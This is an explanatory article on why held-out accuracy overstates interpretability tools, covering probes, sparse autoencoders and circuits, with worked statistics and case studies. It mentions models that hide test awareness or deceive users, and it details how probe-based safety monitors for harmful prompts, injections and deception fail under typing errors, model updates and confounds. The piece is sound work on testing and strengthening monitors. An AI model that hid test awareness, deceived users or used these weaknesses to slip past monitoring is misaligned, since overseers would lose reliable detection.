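# Why held-out accuracy is a weak test of interpretability tools, and how to test them better

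## The tools and what a held-out score measures

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns its input into its output. It matters to AI safety because two models can behave identically on a test while one reasons soundly and the other relies on shortcuts that break on unfamiliar inputs (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*). Developers already use interpretability tools on the models they release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, has sections on measuring whether the model recognises a test without saying so, on inhibiting its internal representations of that awareness, and on "emotion probes".

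The usual evidence that such a tool works is held-out accuracy. The builder sets aside a random sample of the dataset, makes the tool from the rest, and counts how often the tool is right on the sample. This score supports a narrower conclusion than it appears to.

### Activations and the three kinds of tool

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Current chatbots use a design called the transformer, in which every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the two parts of a layer that add to this total. Attention heads mostly move information between token positions, and the multilayer perceptron transforms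 the information at each position separately.

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from an activation. If h is the activation, the probe computes

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, b is a constant added to that sum, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. With h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, 2) and b = −1, the total is 1.5 and the score is 0.82. To train the probe, an analyst runs the model over texts labeled yes or no and adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible, leaving the model itself unchanged.

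In safety work, people use probes as alarms. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest probe averages w·h over a prompt's tokens and raises the alarm if the average passes a threshold. This takes very little extra compute, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Google has since put probes that draw on this work into the public version of Gemini.

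A probe needs someone to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not: it is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. A direction is a list of numbers as long as the activation, and researchers call each one a feature. The rewriting has the form

activation ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where d₁, d₂ and so on are the directions, and each f is zero or positive and gives the strength of that feature on the current token. Training penalises the gap between the two sides and also penalises large values of f, which drives most of them to zero. When Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The sum accounted for at least 65%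 of the variance in the activations, so up to a third of what the model computed at that layer had no feature to describe it.

The features come without names, so a person or another language model looks at the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a feature label, a short description of what the feature responds to. For example, one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and was labeled accordingly. Single neurons can have labels too, though many respond to several unrelated things. A label describes what the model is representing at a given moment.

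A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to whoever found it, carries out a particular behaviour. Barez and colleagues give a simple example from a two-layer transformer that predicts C after the sequence A B C A B. One attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about B. A second head, working at the final B, attends to that position and predicts the token there, C. The user of a circuit wants a causal account of which parts produce the behaviour and by what steps.

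### The random split and its guarantee

A tool can match the examples used to build it and still be useless on others. Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) gives an extreme case, a classifier that stores its examples and gives every input the label of the nearest one. It makes no errors on its own data, since the nearest stored example is the input itself. The analyst therefore shuffles the dataset, builds the tool on one part (the training set) and scores it on the other (the test set).

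The split works on the assumption that the data are i.i.d., independent and identically distributed. Each example is a separate draw from one unchanging source, and the cases that the tool will meet later are further draws from that source. A held-out example is then interchangeable with a future one, and the held-out score is right on average. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far luck can push it off. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy on n held-out examples lies within ε of the true accuracy, where

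ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this gives √(3.69/2,000), or 0.043. So if a probe gets 94% of 1,000 held-out examples right, we can be 95% confident that its true accuracy is within about 4.3 points of 94%. With 100 examples the margin is 13.6 points, and reducing it to one point takes about 18,400 examples. The bound is cautious because it holds for any tool at any level of accuracy. If the true accuracy is near 95%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 1.4 points for 1,000 examples.

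"True accuracy" here means accuracy over an endless supply of examples from the same source. Seldin stresses that if new data come from a different distribution, the measured score no longer estimates the quantity anyone cares about. Even a million held-out examples would only give a more precise estimate of accuracy on the original source.

Common habits weaken the guarantee even there. If an analyst trains a probe at each of 40 layers and reports the best held-out score, the bound has to cover all 40 probes at once, and the margin grows from 4.3 to 6.1 points. If the analyst keeps adjusting the tool in response to the test score, even that correction fails, and the analyst needs fresh data. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), another textbook, notes that popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations.

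Near-copies in the data have a similar effect. If 1,000 test prompts come from 50 templates, and a tool gets either all or none of each template's prompts right, the test set is worth only 50 independent examples for estimating accuracy on new templates from the same source. The margin is then about 19 points.

The held-out score differs by tool. For a probe, it is accuracy on the test set. For a feature label, it is how closely a person's or language model's predictions from the label match the feature's real activations on unseen text. For a circuit, it is faithfulness, meaning how much of the full model's behaviour remains when the analyst disables or replaces everything outside the circuit. Researchers typically measure faithfulness on unseen prompts from the template they used to find the circuit, such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" with different names. According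 to Barez and colleagues, researchers in much of this work define the behaviour by a dataset of queries and consider a circuit successful if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset.

### AUROC and the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate

Accuracy can mislead when a probe is used as an alarm. If one prompt in a hundred is harmful, a probe that never flags a prompt is 99% accurate. Many studies of probes therefore report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four benign prompts score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs of one harmful and one benign prompt, so the AUROC is 10/12,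 or 0.83.

A working alarm also needs a threshold, which AUROC doesn't take into account but the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate does. To measure this rate, the analyst sets the threshold so that the alarm goes off on a chosen share of negative examples, then reports the share of real cases it catches. In the same small example, allowing no false alarms requires a threshold above 0.8, and the probe catches one of the three harmful prompts. If the analyst allows false alarms on one in four negative examples, the threshold can drop to 0.4, and the probe catches all three.

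A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss every harmful prompt at a low false positive rate. For example, a probe might score 40 of 1,000 benign prompts above all 100 harmful ones, and the other 960 below them. Its AUROC would be 0.96. But a 1% false positive rate allows only ten false alarms, and the 40 highest-scoring prompts are all benign, so the probe would catch no harmful prompts at that rate. It would catch all 100 at a 5% rate, which allows 50 false alarms.

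Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found a gap of this kind in real models. They trained probes for harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and then updated the underlying model without changing the probes or thresholds. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. The explanation is that an update that raises every score by the same amount preserves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, but pushes more benign prompts over the threshold.

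### Four claims that a high score seems to support

Someone who reads that a probe for harmful requests has a held-out accuracy of 97% may come away believing any of the following:

1. The property can be decoded from the activations.
2. The tool detects that property and not a confound, something that goes along with the property in the dataset.
3. The model uses what the tool reads.
4. The tool will work in deployment.

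A high score is direct evidence only for decoding, meaning that the activations carry enough information to predict the labels for text from this source. For a feature label or a circuit, the equivalent claim is that it fits the model on such text. Each of the other claims can be false even when the score is high.

Held-out accuracy can miss confounds. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model and a dataset in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that drives the model to choose the masculine article in Spanish then fits the labels "doctor" and "male" equally well. The model is biased if the neuron represents "doctor", but not if it represents "male", because then the model is only expressing a gender given in its input. A held-out sample from that dataset can't separate the two explanations because it contains the same coincidence. *Linear Probes Transfer from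 Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a milder problem with real probes. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, its probes for harmful requests clearly outperformed a method that used only the words. Much of that advantage vanished on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

A probe's high held-out accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. An activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer reads, and a probe will decode it just as well. To find out whether the model uses the information, an analyst has to change the activation and watch the output. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested how well a sparse autoencoder feature detected a person's name and what happened when the feature was removed. The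 feature perfectly separated prompts with the name from prompts without it (AUROC 1.00), even after the prompts were reworded. But removing the feature affected the model's output less after the rewording than before. This weaker effect is a serious problem if the aim is to suppress the name, but not if the aim is to detect it. Faithfulness scores for circuits provide some causal evidence because analysts obtain them by disabling parts of the model, but only for prompts of the kind tested.

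Deployment includes inputs that the dataset left out. An alarm that responds to a confound may do well while the confound and the real target occur together, then fail when users change their habits. The threshold can fail too. In the same study of harmful-request probes, a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. Kramár and colleagues found that probes they had trained on short prompts did not generalise to long ones, where a few harmful lines may sit among thousands of harmless tokens. A random split of the short prompts could not have revealed this failure.

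## Finding out whether a high score means anything

A random split cannot reveal a confound, however large the test set. The argument has three steps:

1. Many different classifiers fit the same dataset equally well.
2. A random split carries every confound in the dataset into the test set.
3. So a held-out score cannot show which of those classifiers the analyst has built.

For linear probes, comparing the number of weights with the number of examples can show that many classifiers fit the data. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a dataset of 784 items with activations of 2,048 numbers each, so a probe has 2,048 weights. There are therefore at least 1,264 independent ways to change the weights without changing any of the 784 scores, including those of held-out items. Two probes that differ in one of these ways have identical held-out accuracy but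 can give opposite answers on a new prompt. The researchers dealt with this by compressing each activation to 16 numbers before training the probe, which removes most of the freedom. But those 16 numbers are chosen to capture the most variation, so a confound that varies strongly across the dataset is likely to survive.

Confounds get into the test set because shuffling spreads them evenly across the split. If 95% of the harmful prompts in a dataset mention a weapon and 5% of the harmless ones do, roughly the same percentages hold in both the training and test sets. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes an extreme case, a lie-detection dataset in which the instructions at the start of each conversation reveal every label.

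Two works from 2020 made this argument about machine learning in general. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than random guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned the positions and not the shapes. A rule based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) would pass the same held-out test. They use the term "shortcut" for a rule that passes such a test but fails elsewhere.

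In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from genetic data. The predictors differed only in which near-duplicate genetic variants they used. All 1,000 did about equally well on held-out data from the mostly British population used for training. Their scores varied far more on other people, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. D'Amour and colleagues call a method "underspecified" if it can return many predictors with equally good held-out scores.

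### A worked example with two signals

Suppose that the label y is +1 for half of the examples and −1 for the other half, and that the activations contain two numbers related to it:

intended signal = y + noise with standard deviation 1

confound = y + noise with standard deviation 0.5

The two noises are normally distributed and independent. The probe answers +1 if its weighted total is positive.

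The most accurate probe weights each number in inverse proportion to the variance of its noise. The variances are 1 and 0.25, so the weights are 1 and 4, and the total is

intended signal + 4 × confound = 5y + noise

The combined noise has variance 1 + 16 × 0.25 = 5 and standard deviation 2.24. The mixed probe is wrong only when this noise exceeds 5, or 2.24 standard deviations, in the wrong direction. That happens 1.3% of the time, so the held-out accuracy is 98.7%. A probe on the intended signal alone is wrong whenever the noise exceeds one standard deviation in the wrong direction, so its accuracy is 84.1%.

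Now suppose that when the probe is used, the confound is independent of the label. It equals z plus the same noise as before, where z is +1 or −1 at random. The mixed probe now computes y + 4z + noise. Half the time z equals y, so the total is 5y + noise, and the probe is right in 98.7% of those cases. The other half of the time the total is −3y + noise, and the probe is right only if the noise is large enough to reverse the sign, which happens in 9.0% of those cases. The average accuracy is 53.9%, little better than guessing.

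| Probe | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy once the confound is independent of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, weights 1 and 4 | 98.7% | 53.9% |
| Confound only | 97.7% | 50.0% |
| Intended signal only | 84.1% | 84.1% |

An analyst who selects probes by held-out accuracy will choose the mixed probe. Its 14.6-point lead on 1,000 test examples is far outside the margin of error.

D'Amour and colleagues would call this a structural failure, because the most accurate predictor for the dataset has to use the confound. They reserve "underspecification" for ties, where different predictors have the same held-out accuracy. There would be a tie if the confound were an exact copy of the intended signal throughout the dataset. Every way of dividing a fixed total weight between the two would then score 84.1% held out, and some arbitrary detail of training would determine how the probe behaved on data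 where the two differed. The analyst could make that probe ignore the confound without losing any held-out accuracy. In the structural case, the same change lowers held-out accuracy by 14.6 points, so a team that judges its probes by held-out accuracy has a reason not to make it.

With real probes, the arbitrary detail may be the wording of a prompt. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested. Each probe is a direction, computed as the difference between the model's average activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël built 36 such directions for each model by wrapping the same tasks in different wordings. Directions built from separate halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 when the wording was the same (1 means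 the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), but the similarity between directions built with different wordings was 0.37. Across four models of one family, the correlation between probe score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the wording, so an analyst could conclude that larger models are more aware of tests or less aware, depending on the prompt used.

Explanations other than probes can also get equal scores. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example for circuits. Two components each copy the input, and the output is on if either component is on. A circuit that contains either component alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly, so faithfulness cannot determine which one to call the mechanism. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) recommend stating all the explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

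### Random labels

An analyst should run four quick controls before any more elaborate test, to see how much of a score comes from something other than the property of interest.

One control is to give the probe labels that mean nothing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this for probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They assigned each distinct word a random tag from the same set of 45 and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising words and memorising their tags. They defined

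selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are about equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the neural network could have achieved most of its score by memorising. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its selectivity rose to 16.6 points and its accuracy barely changed.

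According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), the random task used to measure selectivity is too unlike language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one random tag, so the ideal solution is a lookup table from words to tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes read from a randomly initialised model. The control score therefore depends on how easily the probe can identify the word from the activations, as well as on how much it can memorise, so selectivity is safer for comparing two probes on the same activations than for comparing layers or models.

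For probes that classify whole prompts, the analyst can shuffle the labels across examples. If the held-out score is still clearly above chance, that points to a flaw in the procedure, such as choosing the best of many layers on the test set. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids that flaw with nested cross-validation, which chooses the layer using only the training part of each split. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe that sorted texts into ten emotions scored 63.6% with real labels and 10.6% with shuffled ones, so its procedure looks sound. But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and any confound, so this control can't detect confounds. The mixed probe in the worked example would pass it, scoring 50% on shuffled labels.

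Shuffling can also show that the chance level is higher than it looks. The usual score for an evaluation-awareness probe is the largest distance of its AUROC from 0.5, above or below, at any layer, so a meaningless direction has dozens of chances to score well. Noël produced meaningless directions from published data by randomly swapping which prompt in each pair counted as the positive one. Their scores were between 70% and 116% of the published scores for four models, each tested with two prompt formats.

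### A randomly initialised network

If an analysis works as well on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, as on the trained one, its result is no evidence that training produced the structure it appears to find. The "dead salmon" paper takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

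To apply the control, the analyst runs the whole method on the trained network and on B copies with random weights, and computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 100 it is 1/101, or 0.0099. The researchers used 100 copies to test probes on BERT, another early language model. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but their accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from accuracy on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, accuracy was distinguishable from the random copies only at the middle layers.

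Random networks do well because their layers scramble the input without erasing it. Positive and negative reviews use different words, and a linear probe can recover much of that difference from the scrambled version. A third experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separated what the words contribute from what the layers contribute. It used probes to predict the coordinates of named places from a small model, Pythia-160m, and scored them by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions account for. The model's embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before any layer processes it, gave an R² of about 0.45. Adding random layers reduced it to 0.38. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training had added some spatial information, but much of the spatial information was already in the embeddings.

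A probe that fails this control may still be useful as an alarm, but the analyst has no evidence that it detects anything beyond what random processing of the words would provide, and a word filter might do the same job with less computation. The control can also understate what a trained model has learned. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe on an untrained network scored 96.3% on parts of speech, nearly matching the 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. But selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on the trained layer, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

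The same control applies to other tools, such as sparse autoencoders, which also find plausible-looking features in random transformers. The control requires no retraining, and the versions that need less compute, such as randomising one block of the network, take at most one extra pass over the data.

### A classifier that sees only the text

For safety probes, the most informative simple control is usually a classifier that never sees the activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* describes how to build one. Each prompt becomes a list of word counts, weighted so that common words count for less and rare ones for more (TF-IDF). A logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as the probe, then learns from these counts on the same training and test splits. The paper tests single words, word pairs, short sequences of characters and prompt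 length, and compares its probes with the best of these. Using the best one matters because a weak text classifier makes a probe look good by comparison.

Measured this way, the probes' advantage was 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on the prompts designed to defeat keyword matching and 0.03 to 0.20 on the independent set. The margin also varies widely by property. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 from activations and 0.83 from text, since word counts handle phrases like "not bad" poorly. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports margins of only 0.01 to 0.03 in a Gemma model and 0.03 to 0.08 in a Llama model. On malicious prompts, simple word-count classifiers in *False Sense of Security* (2025) were 84% to 100% accurate, about as good as the probes, and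 both kinds failed on new datasets. The emotion probe's 63.6% is nearly 54 points above chance but only 9 points above the 54.6% from text alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* therefore reports each probe's gain over the strongest baseline.

The comparison is fair only if the text classifier is given all the text the model had processed when it computed the activation. In *Why2Speak*, probes on activations from before the model's written reasoning were modestly better than a classifier trained on the prompt, and probes on activations from after the reasoning were much better. Some of the later gain could come from words in the reasoning, which are not in the prompt.

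In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) makes the control a requirement on the dataset for probes that try to detect whether a model saw particular test questions during training. A probe's score is meaningful only if someone who sees just the text can do no better than chance at telling the seen questions from the unseen ones. The only exact way to ensure this is to split a single pool of questions at random and put half of it into the training data. Datasets that compare old texts with new ones fail this requirement because the topics differ. The evaluation-awareness data that Noël examined also fail. A classifier using 725 word counts separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.993, partly because the test prompts were multiple-choice questions containing words such as "choices".

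In the worked example, when the confound is visible in the text, a text classifier scores 97.7% and the mixed probe adds only one point. This small margin means that the dataset cannot support the claim, but it leaves open whether the model represents the property. The probe on the intended signal scores 84.1%, so it looks worthless next to the text classifier, although it is the one that would still work after the shift. A large margin would not prove that the model represents the property either, because activations can contain confounds that word counts miss, such as tone.

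### Floors and ceilings

A text classifier gives a floor, the score available without the computation that the analyst is looking for. A probe also has a ceiling, the best score that anyone could get from the full input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reporting a probe's position between the two:

share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several simulated studies into one estimate. The model received each study's result and stated sampling error. A study's correct weight depends on its sampling error and on how much the true effects differ between studies, which the model had to infer from the results. The probe was trained to predict the logarithm of the total weight. The floor was the best prediction from the sampling errors alone, and the ceiling was the best prediction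 from everything the model received. Garg could calculate both exactly because the data were simulated.

Garg then changed the data so that sampling error became the main source of variation. The probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. Either the model's representation had got worse or the data now contained less information about the target. The floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09, and the ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of headroom recovered was therefore

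before: (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78

after: (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82

The drop came from the data, and the representation captured about as much of the available information as before. A score of 0.40 is still worse than 0.64 for someone who relies on the probe, but they now know that a better probe could gain at most 0.07 and that any larger improvement would need more informative inputs.

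Garg also calculated floors for four well-known studies of probes on language models. One of them used Othello, a board game in which a move can flip the opponent's discs. Garg calculated the Othello floor from which player placed each disc, ignoring flips, and the other three from the text.

| What the probe predicts | Measure | Floor | Published probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places in New York City | R² | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
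| Othello board as black, white or empty (linear probe) | Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello board as mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| A user's age, gender, education and economic status | Accuracy | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 |

A score of 0.97 is strong evidence in the translation test, where the text classifier is at chance, but almost no evidence in the case of user attributes. The user conversations were role-played to reveal those attributes, so they can't show whether the model represents those attributes.

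Both the ceiling and the baseline have errors. Nobody knows the exact ceiling for most language tasks, and an estimate that is too low makes the probe look better than it is. Garg avoided this for the published language-model probes by setting the ceiling to 1, which can only understate the share recovered. Braun found that a baseline can also be too noisy to subtract safely. When Braun re-estimated the correction on different random splits, it varied more than the chance results used to judge significance. Accounting for this variation raised the study's one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

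### When held-out accuracy is enough

The held-out test is a good first check because it takes little work and rules out useless tools early. A probe that scores at chance on held-out data from the same source as its training data is not worth testing further until someone improves it.

Held-out accuracy is sufficient if the aim is detection and the test examples are a fresh, correctly labelled random sample of the cases the tool will be used on. Suppose a company wants to flag billing complaints and tests a probe on 1,000 randomly chosen messages from last week, carefully labelled by staff. If the messages change slowly, the score is a good forecast of the probe's accuracy next week. Even a confound does no harm, as long as it accompanies complaints as often next week as it did last week. Under those conditions, the mixed probe, at 98.7%, is better than the one that uses only the intended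 signal.

A random sample of rare misbehaviour is hard to get. If a model deceives its user in one conversation out of 100,000, a random sample of 100,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no cases. Finding 100 cases, enough to estimate the true positive rate to within 13.6 points, would take about ten million conversations. Builders therefore get positive examples from a different source, for instance by telling a model to lie. The false positive rate is much easier to estimate, because ordinary conversations are plentiful.

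Correct labels are also scarce. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A false statement may be a lie or a mistake, and the transcript may not show which. When a behaviour is rare, even careful reviewers can be wrong about most of the cases they flag. Suppose 10 of 10,000 conversations are deceptive, and reviewers catch all ten but wrongly flag 1% of the honest ones. They will label about 110 conversations as deceptive, and about 100 of those labels will be wrong.

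Fresh data become outdated when users change their behaviour, attackers learn what sets off the alarm, or the developer updates the model, as with Shire and Kim's frozen probes. Misbehaviour that might first appear in a future model is even harder to test for, because there are no cases to sample until that model exists.

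## Testing a probe on data from new sources

When an analyst can't draw a random sample of the cases where a probe will be used, the closest substitute is data from sources that nobody used to build the probe. A confound in one collection of prompts may be missing from another, so testing on new sources can expose it. This test has no guarantee like Hoeffding's inequality, because nothing limits how much sources can differ.

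Most of the evidence concerns probes that detect malicious prompts. These prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions planted in an email, web page or tool output that an AI agent reads). Researchers have published dozens of datasets of such prompts, so it is easy to train a probe on some and test it on others.

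### The procedure

1. List the ways in which the data in use may differ from the training data. The usual ones are source, topic, length, language, format and typing errors.
2. Hold out whole sources, not random rows.
3. Choose the layer, the probe design and the threshold without using the held-out source.
4. Report the score on each source separately.

Each difference on the list needs its own test. Analysts can often use existing datasets to test differences in source and topic. For typing errors, they can edit the prompts they already have so that only the errors differ.

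A leave-one-dataset-out test holds out each source in turn. Sources can overlap, so the analyst should first remove duplicates. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found that exact duplicates across datasets made up 10.5% of a collection of 18 datasets. All of the duplicates were harmless prompts.

The third step requires an inner loop. With 29 sources, the analyst sets one aside and divides the other 28 into, say, five groups of whole sources. For each layer, the analyst trains a probe on four groups and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until each group has been tested. The analyst then picks the layer that did best, retrains the probe on all 28 sources, and only then tests it on the one set aside. Repeating this for all 29 sources takes 145 probes per layer plus 29 final ones, which is practical for linear probes. Fomin skipped the inner loop when comparing four models and picked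 each model's layer by its leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, so those scores are somewhat inflated.

Reporting results at two thresholds is useful. Results at the threshold chosen on the training sources show how the probe would perform on a new source without adjustment, while results at a threshold reset on the new source show whether recalibration could restore its performance. The two thresholds can differ widely. In Fomin's results, the best threshold for individual datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73.

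### A malicious-prompt probe on 29 datasets

For *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) collected 168,440 prompts, about a third of them malicious, from 29 public datasets. Their basic probe is linear and reads the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, at the final token of the user's message.

This probe had an AUROC of 0.998 in five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles all the prompts into five parts and tests on each part in turn. Its average AUROC was 0.81 in the leave-one-dataset-out test. Four other designs, which read more of the message, averaged between 0.84 and 0.92.

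Those averages cover only seven datasets, because the other 22 contain only malicious or only harmless prompts and AUROC requires both. For the linear probe, the standard deviation across the seven was 0.164, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.15 on the average. The margin is this wide despite the tens of thousands of prompts in the seven datasets because the number of independent sources limits the precision, as it does with prompts built from templates.

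The loss is larger at a strict threshold. With the false positive rate set to 1% on each dataset, the linear probe caught 38.9% of malicious prompts on average, compared with 97.4% in cross-validation. On individual datasets, it caught between 0.5% and 93.5%.

The scores on single datasets are the most informative. This table gives the accuracy of three designs at a fixed threshold of 0.5:

| Held-out dataset | Contents | Linear, last token | Weighted average of all tokens | Highest-scoring tokens |
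|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 96.0% | 98.1% | 99.2% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 43.0% | 64.2% | 68.2% |
| InjecAgent | Injections in tool outputs | 100.0% | 56.1% | 6.6% |
| xLAM | Harmless tool use | 7.3% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| APIGen-MT | Harmless tool use over several turns | 0.4% | 2.8% | 2.9% |

The linear probe scored perfectly on InjecAgent, but it also flagged 93% to 99.6% of the harmless tool-use prompts in the two rows below, so it may be responding to the format of tool use. The other two designs do well on xLAM but miss many of the injections. An average over datasets would hide these failures.

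### Typing errors and AUROC

David and colleagues also tested the linear probe on prompts with ordinary typing errors. They replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key in the last word and in an earlier one, changed a question mark to a full stop, capitalised a stray letter, and added or removed the final full stop. On average, 3.3 characters changed per prompt. The intended meaning almost always stayed clear. A language model acting as judge found that the tested models interpreted the intent the same way in 94.6% of pairs of original and mistyped prompts. Half of these pairs had much heavier errors.

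| Prompts | AUROC | True positive rate at 1% false positives | True positive rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.998 | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| With typing errors | 0.993 | 85.4% | 96.7% |

The errors barely change the AUROC, but at a 1% false positive rate the probe now misses 14.6% of malicious prompts, up from 2.6%. AUROC is the true positive rate averaged over every false positive rate from 0% to 100%, so false positive rates below 1% get only one hundredth of the weight. An alarm has to operate in that range when most traffic is harmless.

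These figures are roughly consistent. A loss of 12 points at false positive rates between 0% and 1% contributes 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 points to the average. If the loss then falls steadily from 12 points to 2.8 between 1% and 5%, it averages 7.4 points over that range and adds 7.4 × 0.04 = 0.30 points. Together, the two ranges account for 0.42 of the total drop of 0.55 points, so there is almost no loss at false positive rates above 5%.

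The harm is also concentrated in a few prompts. The median malicious prompt's score barely changed, but for one in twenty malicious prompts, the score fell by 0.49 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

Resetting the threshold does not help, because the researchers had already reset it on the misspelled prompts to keep false positives at 1%. Shire and Kim found a different failure after model updates, where the probe still ranked examples well and only the threshold was wrong.

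The same arithmetic can make an improvement look too small. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) combined information from all layers of nine models to detect unsafe prompts. Their method beat the best single-layer probe by only 0.014 AUROC, but at a 3% false positive rate it caught 7.9 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts.

### Which remedies worked for typing errors

A wrong key rotates the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average. About ten tokens later, less than 15% of the effect remains. The linear probe reads a single token at the end of the message, close to several of the errors, where the effect is still nearly at full strength. A small neural network reading the same token did no better, losing 12.5 points.

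David and colleagues tried three remedies. One was to read more tokens, which worked well when the errors were near the end of the message and less well when every second word had one:

| Probe | Points lost, errors near the end | Points lost, error in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, plain average of all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
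| Neural network, weighted average of all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Neural network, highest-scoring tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

The losses are drops in the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. A plain average over tokens dilutes the effect of one bad token, but hundreds of them can still distort it.

Training the linear probe on misspelled prompts cut its loss from 12.0 points to 3.7. The most effective remedy for a single-token probe was to add about 30 tokens of fixed, neutral text after the user's message, read the probe at the end of that text, and discard the text before the model replied. The effect of the misspellings had faded by the end of the added text, and the loss was 0.6 points.

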